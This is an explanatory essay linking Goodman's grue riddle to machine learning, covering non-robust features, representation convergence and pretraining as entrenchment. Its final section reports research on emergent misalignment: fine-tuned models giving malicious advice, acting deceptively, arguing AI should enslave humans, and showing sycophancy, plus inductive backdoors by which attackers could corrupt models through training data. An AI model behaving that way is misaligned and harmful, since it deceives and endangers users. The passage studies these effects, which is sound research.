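Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The random version may be flawed because the alterations could have added slight visible traces of the new class. Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

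The fixed version is a stricter test, and its training data are ambiguous. "Looks like a dog" and "has the invisible features of a cat" both predicted the label "cat" in training. A network that had learned the visible rule would label ordinary dogs as cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so the invisible features must often have outweighed the visible ones.

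These features are projectible within the training distribution, at least by the standards of machine learning. A network learned them from one set of photographs and used them successfully on new ones, which would not have worked if the features were overfitted noise. Human eyesight is therefore a poor test of which features will keep working on new images from the same source. The result does not extend to images from other sources, and an adversarial example is a distribution shift that someone has designed to make the feature indicate the wrong class.

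Whether an alteration counts as small also depends on the measure of distance. In the example above, the original and altered cat photographs are almost identical by plain distance, but their patterns differ by six standard deviations. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from this mismatch between two measures of distance. They conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", since people chose the measure by which the two images are alike. The innate sense of similarity that Quine described would be one such measure.

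### Buckner's deeper riddle

Buckner argues that these findings reopen Goodman's riddle. Many philosophers had accepted Quine's answer that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that fits the world fairly well. But Quine offered this only as a practical reason to start from the predicates that seem natural to us, and he expected mature sciences to gradually replace them with the predicates of their best theories. His argument doesn't rule out projectible predicates that are alien to us. If networks can detect such predicates, science might progress faster by starting from them.

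Buckner's main example is protein folding. On its first entry in an international prediction contest, the deep-learning system AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such systems use patterns of interaction that are spread across the whole protein chain and are too complex for people to grasp, and that these patterns resemble the features in photographs that people cannot see.

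This is a good argument against rejecting a predictive feature just because people can't perceive it. It doesn't provide a new test of projectibility, though, because an alien predicate's success so far doesn't show that it is projectible, just as green and grue predict equally well before *t*.

Buckner also warns that a feature that predicts well may be an artefact of the method of observation rather than a real feature of the world. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about the position and brightness of the light source, but its appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light. While living in Germany, Buckner used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had no visual migraines anywhere else in Germany, so the aura was a perfect sign of being in that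 forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

Other features may be real even though people cannot detect them. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. We could not explain a mating display properly if we dismissed those contrasts as artefacts.

The line between the two is hard to draw, and Buckner accepts that it partly depends on the investigator's purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of lens flares into a *Star Trek* film, so they are not artefacts there. The distinction still helps in judging projectibility. A lens flare will keep indicating the sun's position as long as the photographer uses the same lens, so an artefact can support good predictions while both the world and the instrument stay the same. For a feature in photographs that people cannot see, the instrument includes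 the network's design and training.

Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. Researchers would classify artefacts and trace each type to its cause, as they did when they found that chequerboard patterns in generated images came from the step size of one operation in the network. They would also use triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question in several ways and trust recurring answers more. Finally, they would test whether changing the feature changes anything else. For example, taking migraine medicine would remove the aura without changing the forest.

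### Changing the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, in effect carried out a triangulation. They pointed out that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the features only with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled images. Even a meaningless pattern can predict a label if someone has planted it in the images of one class. Li and colleagues reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under other training methods as well, and they tried three that use no labels:

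- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing parts of an image;
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from an image.

They made images that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of supervised networks and used each method to train new networks on them. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and divided that classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning but 0.141 with diffusion.

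Adversarial examples showed the same pattern. Those made for one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks with other designs but rarely fooled a network of the same design trained by another method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method.

That makes them look more like lens flare than like plumage, but the evidence isn't conclusive. If a training method normally reaches 90% on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.307 corresponds to about 28%, still well above guessing. A method trained without labels also gains little from learning a faint pattern that barely affects the rest of the image, even if the pattern is really there. And the experiment doesn't undermine the finding that these features predict the labels of new photographs, which Li and colleagues also observed under supervised learning.

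Li and colleagues also challenged Ilyas and colleagues' report that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces networks that resist attack. They trained a network on such images by contrastive learning, and its accuracy under a stronger attack was 0.23%. So the weakness may not come from the data alone.

Not all adversarial examples involve predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that do not, and that networks trained on these learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and argues that researchers should treat them separately.

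### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare how whole networks represent their inputs. If networks with different designs and different training data all grouped things in the same way, that might be because the groups exist in the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a more fundamental reality.

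"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. It then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, it listed the ten other images that the vision model placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. The similarity score is the average share of images in the first list whose captions appear in the second.

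Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, up to about 0.16. A score of 0.16 means 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

They suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

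### How much the networks agree

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that scores comparing all the similarities in two representations at once rise with the number of dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

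Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole procedure and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data gave. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used overall measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about the distances.

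*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each representation by the shortest possible set of links, and more capable models shared more of the links. Agreement fell when the lengths of the links also had to match.

A more serious criticism is that 1,024 images are too few to test fine distinctions. In a set that small, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million images, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35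 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer in a larger set. That is true, but it does not explain why agreement between models of the same kind fell much less. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of all items, so that it grew with the set, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

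Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that do better on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer agree more with vision models. This may depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that performance on a general-knowledge test had a correlation of 0.66 with agreement with a vision model when the captions were detailed and written by people, and 0.46 when they were the short Wikipedia ones. It found no significant correlation between mathematical ability and agreement. Even with detailed captions, agreement between vision and language models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

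### Real kinds or common causes

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they learned from different sources. Language models learn from much the same internet text, and vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect the broad agreement they found, given overlapping internet data. Captions make agreement even more likely, because a person who writes "a dog on a beach" has already sorted the image into human categories.

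Networks also share much of their design. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. One of the three causes they propose, the preference for simple solutions, is a shared inductive bias that could make networks agree whether or not the world is simple in the same way.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 problems, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical structure. Similarity was higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). We would expect the opposite if similarity came from understanding the same reality. In a separate comparison, networks with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained networks were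 (0.612).

These figures may be too high. Gröger and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks get inflated scores on this scale, and Usama and Chang did not apply the group's correction. A nearest-neighbour measure did confirm the difference between hard and easy problems, but the pattern was reversed in mathematics, where similarity was higher on the problems that models solved. Still, the result for random weights is hard to reconcile with the idea that high similarity must come from learning about the world.

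Adversarial examples are another reason for caution about agreement between networks. When several networks give the same wrong answer for an altered image of a panda, they have also converged, on a feature that people cannot see. Li and colleagues found that this agreement persisted when the networks' design changed but mostly disappeared when the training method changed. The value of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how much the networks differ in the respects that could have caused their errors.

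Colour is perhaps the best case for convergence on something real. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and compared these similarities with those in language models trained on text. Both sets roughly matched the similarities people perceive. But cameras record colour in three channels chosen to suit human eyes, and people wrote the text, so human vision could have shaped both results.

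Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence. In an idealised world, certain contrastive learners come to represent the similarity of two events *a* and *b* as

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

plus a constant. Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two events occur close together in time, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their separate probabilities. The value is high for events that occur together more often than chance would predict. It does not depend on what the events are called, provided that each event has exactly one name in each vocabulary.

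This does not answer Goodman if all the training data come from before *t*. If each event is the sighting of a stone with a certain colour on a certain date, translating "green" and "blue" into "grue" and "bleen" only renames the events. A network trained on grue descriptions would therefore learn the same similarities between the sightings in its data as one trained on green descriptions. But a sighting after *t* has probability zero in those data, so the formula contains 0/0 and gives no similarity for it. The two networks could then agree about everything in their training data and still make different predictions about the next emerald.

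## Established use as the test, and what pretraining adds

Goodman's solution to the riddle relies on a record of past predictions. English speakers have predicted many times that something will be green, and outside philosophy nobody has predicted that anything will be grue. Goodman called this history of use entrenchment and held that it makes "green" projectible. A language model also has a history of predictions, because its developers train it to predict a huge amount of text before they give it any particular task. Researchers have tested whether that history determines which of two rules the model adopts when both fit the examples equally well.

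### Goodman's rules

Goodman considered hypotheses of the form "all Fs are Gs". At any given time, such a hypothesis can be:

- **supported**, if someone has examined an F and found it to be G;
- **violated**, if someone has examined an F and found that it was not G;
- **exhausted**, if people have already examined every F, so that the hypothesis makes no further predictions.

Suppose the gemmologist's notebook lists 100 emeralds, all green.

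| Hypothesis | Supported | Violated | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are blue | no | yes | no |
| All emeralds in an unopened mine are green | no | no | no |
| All emeralds in the notebook are green | yes | no | yes |
| All emeralds are green | yes | no | no |
| All emeralds are grue | yes | no | no |

Only the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. They conflict over emeralds first examined after *t*, and Goodman uses entrenchment to choose between them.

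People project a predicate when they adopt a hypothesis containing it after examining some but not all of the relevant cases, and each projection adds to the predicate's entrenchment. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) explains how to compare whole hypotheses of the form "All Fs are Gs". One is better entrenched than another if its F or its G has a much longer record of projection than the rival's, and its other predicate has a record at least as long. Both hypotheses here are about emeralds, so the green hypothesis is better entrenched because "green" has a much longer record than "grue".

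In 1970 Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler added a condition. A hypothesis overrides a conflicting one if it is better entrenched and does not conflict with a third that is even better entrenched. A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and if every conflicting hypothesis that also meets those three requirements is overridden.

Corfield's emeraphires, which are emeralds if observed before *t* and sapphires otherwise, show why the condition matters. All those observed so far are green, so "all emeraphires are green" and "all emeraphires are grue" both fit the evidence. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", so the simple comparison would favour the first hypothesis, which predicts green sapphires. But that hypothesis conflicts with "all sapphires are blue", which is better entrenched because people have projected "sapphire" far more often than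 "emeraphire". The first hypothesis therefore cannot override "all emeraphires are grue", which is projectible under Goodman's theory even though both its terms are strange.

The test also can't be used to choose between conflicting hypotheses that are equally entrenched. People have made predictions about both cows and grass for thousands of years, so we can't use that record to determine which one a classifier should rely on.

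### New terms and historical accidents

The rule seems to bar new scientific terms, which have no record of use when scientists coin them. Goodman replied that a short record counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis conflicts with a better entrenched one. Entrenchment also belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out rather than to the word, so a new word for green things would have the same record as "green".

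A term for a new class can inherit entrenchment from a parent, an older predicate that applies to the class as a whole. Suppose chemists isolate a metal and name it novium. The predicate "metallic element" applies to copper, tin and now novium. Chemists have projected it for centuries, so "novium" inherits entrenchment from it. A term for things that are novium if examined before *t* and tin otherwise inherits nothing from this parent, because the things it covers are not a single metal.

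Inheritance doesn't answer the complaint that entrenchment is a historical accident. If our ancestors had projected grue, by the same rule we should expect blue emeralds after *t*. Goodman accepted this. He thought people's first choices of predicate were largely a matter of chance and that habit then made them right. He also doubted that innate dispositions could explain the choices. A disposition to pick out green things would need some feature of green to respond to, and that feature would be the real test of projectibility. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* defends a similar view, arguing that discoveries about the psychology of projection cannot replace entrenchment.

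Dorst thinks the complaint conflates two tasks, separating good inductions from bad ones and justifying the good ones. Goodman took on only the first, since he regarded a good description as justification enough. Most philosophers want more, and so do people who have to rely on a prediction. A predicate's record is how often people have projected it, not how often they were right. Astrologers, for example, have projected "born under Leo" for about two thousand years. Failed predictions violate a hypothesis and rule it out, but among the hypotheses that remain, even a long history of mistakes counts in a predicate's favour.

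Goodman's rule also can't justify the expectation that it will keep working. Dorst calls a hypothesis "protoprojectible" if it is projectible before *t* or unprojectible after *t*. So far, every projectible hypothesis the rule has picked out has also been protoprojectible. To expect the rule to keep working after *t*, Goodman would have to say that "projectible" is better entrenched than "protoprojectible", which assumes the rule. Dorst does not consider this fatal, since Goodman never promised that kind of support.

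### Which predicate have people been using?

Goodman thought that rival tests tacitly relied on entrenchment. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a painter can represent green things at any date with one pigment but needs two for grue things. Goodman replied that a patch of black and white cross-hatching could represent grue at every date. Barker and Achinstein could exclude the cross-hatching only by insisting on the customary ways of representing colour, which would be an appeal to entrenchment. Dorst points out that the same reply works against almost any test stated in words, because a grue speaker can interpret the words differently.

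Dorst then uses this reply against entrenchment itself, drawing on a problem that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work and published in 1982. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so to be consistent with their past use they should have answered 5. Their past answers fit both interpretations, and the sceptic asks what fact about them shows that they meant plus.

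They might say they had learned the rule of making two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But they have also counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" they meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap formed from two heaps if either had 57 or more marbles. Each further rule contains words the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.

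Dorst's argument against entrenchment goes as follows.

1. To measure how entrenched green is, we need to know which class people have picked out with the word "green".
2. Before *t*, everything that people have correctly called green is also grue. Pointing at examples therefore can't show which class they meant, and a description only adds more words to interpret.
3. The record of past use therefore fits "people have projected green" and "people have projected grue" equally well.
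4. If some fact about speakers did settle which class they meant, it would also distinguish green from grue, and there would be a test other than entrenchment.

Looking only at one's own past use of "green" does not help, since the sceptic's question was already about one person's past use. Goodman could reply that every explanation must take something for granted, and that we may as well start from the fact that we share a language. Dorst finds it arbitrary to trust a regularity in how people speak while doubting one in the colour of emeralds. That seems right as an objection to Goodman, who held that no general difference except entrenchment separates projectible from unprojectible predicates. It is weaker against someone who thinks that people simply see green and have to work out grue, but such a person has less need of entrenchment.

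A trained network's weights determine what it will output for 68 + 57, even if it has never received those numbers, and running it shows the answer. This settles part of Kripke's question. But Kripke raised the same point about people's dispositions and replied that how someone would answer does not settle how they *should* answer, and likewise a network that outputs 5 might have learned quus correctly or plus badly.

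### Pretraining as a record of use

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict words in a large collection of text. If we treat each predicted word as a projection, the features that helped with many of these predictions are the network's entrenched predicates. When a pretrained network is fine-tuned on a small dataset that fits several features equally well, it should generalize from the features it has used most. Unlike Goodman's record of past projections, in which failed projections also count, pretraining strengthens features that predict well and weakens those that don't.

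Linguists had already designed a suitable test. "The dog can swim" becomes the question "Can the dog swim?", and at least two rules fit it. The surface rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Researchers train a network only on sentences for which both rules produce the same question, then give it one for which they produce different questions, such as "The dog that can bark will swim". The structural rule gives "Will the dog that can bark swim?", while the surface rule gives "Can the dog that bark will swim?"

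In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tried this on networks without pretraining and added a second task, changing the tense of verbs. Every design choice they varied affected how the networks generalised, including some with no obvious connection to grammar. But only a built-in tree structure, which groups words into phrases, consistently favoured the structural rule on both tasks. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested networks that had no built-in trees but had been pretrained on ordinary text. These networks followed structural rules in both English and German, while networks trained only on the task did not.

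Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining a model needs to develop such a preference. They made 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface one. For example, all the sentences with one label might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the". They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion.

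A little pretraining was enough for the networks to represent the linguistic features, so they could use them when nothing else predicted the label. They needed far more pretraining before they preferred those features to the surface ones. Only the version pretrained on 30 billion words did so with any regularity, and not on every task. This is close to Goodman's distinction between having a predicate and projecting it. English speakers can define "grue" and apply it correctly, but they don't use it to make predictions.

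These studies are now mostly of historical interest because their models were tiny by 2026 standards. They are better evidence of how a preference forms than of which preferences current models have.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025) trained small models on question formation and a verb task. The models tended to learn the structural rule when the data included clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, as in "The dog that the cat chased can swim". Simpler data led to the surface rule, and data with too little variety led the models to memorise patterns instead of learning either rule. With intermediate data, some runs settled on one rule and some on the other, while others kept switching during training. Goodman's theory also gives no way to choose between two hypotheses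 when neither is clearly better entrenched, but it leaves the choice open, whereas a training run in effect chooses one at random.

### Whether the preference survives new words

On Goodman's account, entrenchment belongs to classes and should survive translation. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by training small models on one language and then on English, to see whether they made a verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular, so the two rules require different verb forms. The researchers removed deeply nested sentences, and sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, from the English text. For each first language, they trained some models on first-language text that included such sentences and others on text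 that did not. Differences between these models in English could therefore come only from the first stage.

The table shows how often the models gave a grammatical English sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the gain when the researchers assigned new code numbers to all the vocabulary in the English stage, so that the two stages shared no words.

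| First language | Without the evidence | With the evidence | Gain in points | Gain with no shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Even with the largest gain, the models were still wrong on more than a third of the pairs. The gains for the other languages were small. On a second test made from naturally occurring sentences, only the English gain was clearly above zero.

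The English result in the last column is the most relevant to Goodman. Only the symbols changed between the two stages, which both used English, with the same grammar and the same classes of things to talk about. Entrenchment in Goodman's sense would have carried over completely, but the models' preference almost disappeared. Keeping just 1,000 shared words and word fragments restored the whole gain. In these networks, the record seems to belong to particular symbols, and a new symbol benefits only if it appears alongside familiar ones.

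The method may partly explain this. During the English stage, Yamaguchi and colleagues adjusted only the network's representations of individual words. They also used a small model, so larger models with ordinary training might transfer more.

### Languages that no people speak

A strong record could also make a network too conservative to learn an unfamiliar rule, which would parallel the complaint about new scientific terms. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on English text altered in ways not found in any human language. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, with that of the same models on unaltered text. The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity for three models, with their approximate numbers of weights.

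| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of each sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Grammatical marker moved four words along | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Even-numbered words separated from odd ones | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Words shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

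With random shuffling, which leaves no rule to learn, the gap grew slightly with model size within the Qwen family, from 33.6% in the smallest model to 39.3% in the largest. The largest model had little trouble with reversed text or moved markers, but shuffling by a fixed rule still noticeably hurt its performance.

This fits Goodman's theory fairly well. The altered texts violate the ordinary rules of English on almost every line, so they are not ambiguous, and on his theory a violated hypothesis is eliminated however well entrenched it is. Pretraining on ordinary text didn't stop the larger models from learning rules that no human language follows, though the remaining gaps suggest that familiar word order still helped. Jia and colleagues credit the improvement to the larger models' better grasp of meaning. But larger models have also had more pretraining, so we can't tell from the comparison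 which made the difference.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a rule from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, so any preference between rules that fit the examples equally well must come from its earlier training and its design. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted versions of GPT-3 with examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested the models on cases where the features disagreed. When the features were a text's sentiment and its punctuation, the models strongly favoured sentiment.

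Adding an instruction, or replacing arbitrary labels with meaningful words, often moved the models towards the other feature, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these results are also historical. They show that a pretrained model's preference can be close to what a person would assume, since few readers would think that someone was sorting film reviews by their punctuation.

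Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared models with people more directly in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. In an earlier experiment, people learned the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", from examples of coloured shapes of various sizes. There were 112 possible meanings, from "blue" to "the same shape as a yellow object". The models received the same examples as text. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time for meanings that needed only "and", "or" and "not", compared with 93.2% for people. For meanings that depended on the other objects in the set, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people scored 79.2%.

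When asked to state its rule, GPT-4 gave one that matched its own answers for 96.3% of objects in the simpler group. On average, these rules fit 90.1% of the labels it had already received, but by the end it had produced a rule equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the meanings. For example, when "wudsy" meant "circle and blue", it gave the rule "large and blue", which fit 85% of the known labels. Its high accuracy therefore often came from rules that overlapped with the intended one but differed from it.

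Loo and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemma 7B, on people's answers. It accounted for 84.8% of the variation in their answers to new lists of objects, including many of their mistakes. When fine-tuned on the *correct* answers instead, it accounted for only 57.6%. The match with people also extended to 20 meanings that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning, but these shared components with the others. Fine-tuning made almost no difference for two meanings based on a new concept, whether an object's shape has the majority or minority colour. So pretraining had supplied much of what the model needed to project predicates as people do, but the close match required training on human answers and did not extend far beyond the concepts in those answers.

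### When past use is a reason for trust

Pretraining often explains which rule a network projects, but a history of use can't be the whole explanation. A model's pretraining text contains only sentences written before a certain date. If *t* is later than that date, Kripke's sceptic can describe every sentence in the text that contains "green" as being about grue. Models still apply "green" much as people do, so something else, such as the preference for simple functions, must favour green.

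Goodman's idea of an *overhypothesis* may describe pretraining better than entrenchment does. Suppose someone draws a few red marbles from a bag. If they have already emptied other bags from the same stack and found that each held marbles of only one colour, they have good reason to expect the rest of this bag to be red. The overhypothesis is that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. A network pretrained on a lot of English has similar evidence about question formation, because many other English constructions depend on phrases rather than on the order of words. On this account, the structural rule gets its support from those constructions, not from how often the network has used phrases to make predictions. But someone still has to decide which bags belong to the same stack, and a grue-like definition of "stack" would lead to different predictions.

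For questions about English, the decision is fairly safe. The structural rule is correct because English speakers follow it, so a large record of what they say is direct evidence for it. Established use does not determine what is true of emeralds or chest X-rays, so a pretrained network's preference on those questions needs support from evidence about the stones and the patients.

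## Which rule chat models take from ambiguous fine-tuning data

When developers fine-tune a chat model on one narrow task, the examples usually fit at least two rules. Suppose every example is a medical question with a harmful answer. The rule "give harmful answers to medical questions" fits them all, and so does "be the kind of speaker who gives harmful answers". The two rules imply different answers to every question outside medicine, and the dataset contains none.

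The narrow rule has the form of grue, with the question's subject in place of the date, and the broad rule resembles green. But developers who fine-tune a model for one task usually want the narrow rule, so that the model behaves as before on everything else. A preference for simple rules can therefore work against them.

### Insecure code and the security class

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not disclose them. On subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where a "misaligned" answer is roughly one that is harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. In such studies, another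 language model usually scores the answers.

The experiment had two controls. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. Since the second control contained the same answers as the original dataset, the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley, Tan and colleagues suggested that the answers were consistent with a well-meaning assistant when users gave a legitimate reason, but were better explained by a malicious speaker when they did not.

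*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) qualifies that contrast by training newer models on the same classroom dataset. On the standard test questions, such as how to make money quickly, the GPT-4.1 models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers added a note to each question saying that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes, the rate rose to an average of 7.1% over seven training runs, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o's rate with the note was only 0.3%. The classroom requests changed the rule that GPT-4.1 learned, but part of the malicious behaviour remained and appeared when a question resembled the training data.

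### Old bird names

Harmless narrow behaviour can also spread. Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe several cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named a bird species by a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. It said that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model to name only Israeli dishes, and it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. They warn that attackers could use such effects to corrupt a model through its training data.

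In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found a similar effect when they fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions whose answers leaned left or right. The models shifted in the same direction on subjects far from economics. Putting a few slanted examples in an ordinary model's prompt moved its answers the same way, but less far. The fine-tuned models seemed to take on particular characters that suited the details of the data, and did not become uniformly right-wing.

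Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird result in Bayesian terms. Let *D* be the bird data, *B* a speaker for whom it is the nineteenth century, and *N* a speaker who is modern except when naming birds. Then

*P*(*B* | *D*) / *P*(*N* | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *B*) / *P*(*D* | *N*)] × [*P*(*B*) / *P*(*N*)].

Both speakers would answer the bird questions the same way, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the data don't change the odds between *B* and *N*. But they rule out an ordinary modern assistant. If such an assistant used an archaic name once in 20 answers, the chance of 208 archaic names in a row would be less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰.

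The choice between *B* and *N* therefore depends on the prior, and Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the prior comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1 has learned from many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and presumably none by people who sound modern on every subject except birds. This resembles the idea that pretraining entrenches some predicates more than others. The researchers acknowledge that they explained the result only after seeing it, and they offer no general theory that would have predicted it.

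### The cost of a narrow rule

A network's prior may take the form of a bias toward smaller changes to its weights. Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice and found that narrow solutions needed larger weights than broad ones to fit the training data equally well. Anna Soligo and colleagues also found the broad solution more efficient and more stable.

The earlier calculation with yards and feet shows how this could happen. Suppose a chat model has one internal feature for harmful answers in general and another, half as large, for harmful answers about medicine. The smallest change in weights that produces the training answers then puts 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80%, of the effect on the general feature. That feature also affects answers about cars and money, so most of the harmful behaviour spreads to them. Real networks are far more complicated, but in this calculation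 the broad rule has more effect than the narrow one only because its feature is larger.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training runs that avoided the broad solution. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They varied how the training step size rose and fell, hoping to reach different solutions. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one fit the training data at least as well as the other and behaved better on other questions.

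On the 24 standard questions, the largest such advantage was 16 or 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 everyday questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harm, so most of it was noise from a small test. Runs that fit the financial advice better generally behaved worse elsewhere.

This failure doesn't show that better solutions can't be found, since the search covered one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried a wider range of changes on five models. For each pair of subjects, they compared how often models trained on one subject gave unsafe answers on it and on the other. The two rates fell close to a straight line when plotted on the probit scale, much as accuracies did in the study by Miller and colleagues. Changing the learning rate, the length of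 training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the line.

Training only some of the layers changed the line itself. After training on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Among models that had learned the medical behaviour well and gave unsafe medical answers at the same rate, training only the last layers spread the behaviour less. Developers can therefore get a narrower rule from the same data by changing which layers they train.

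This did not work for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Models that learned sycophancy from legal questions showed it about as often on financial ones, whichever layers the researchers trained.

### Characters or closeness to the data

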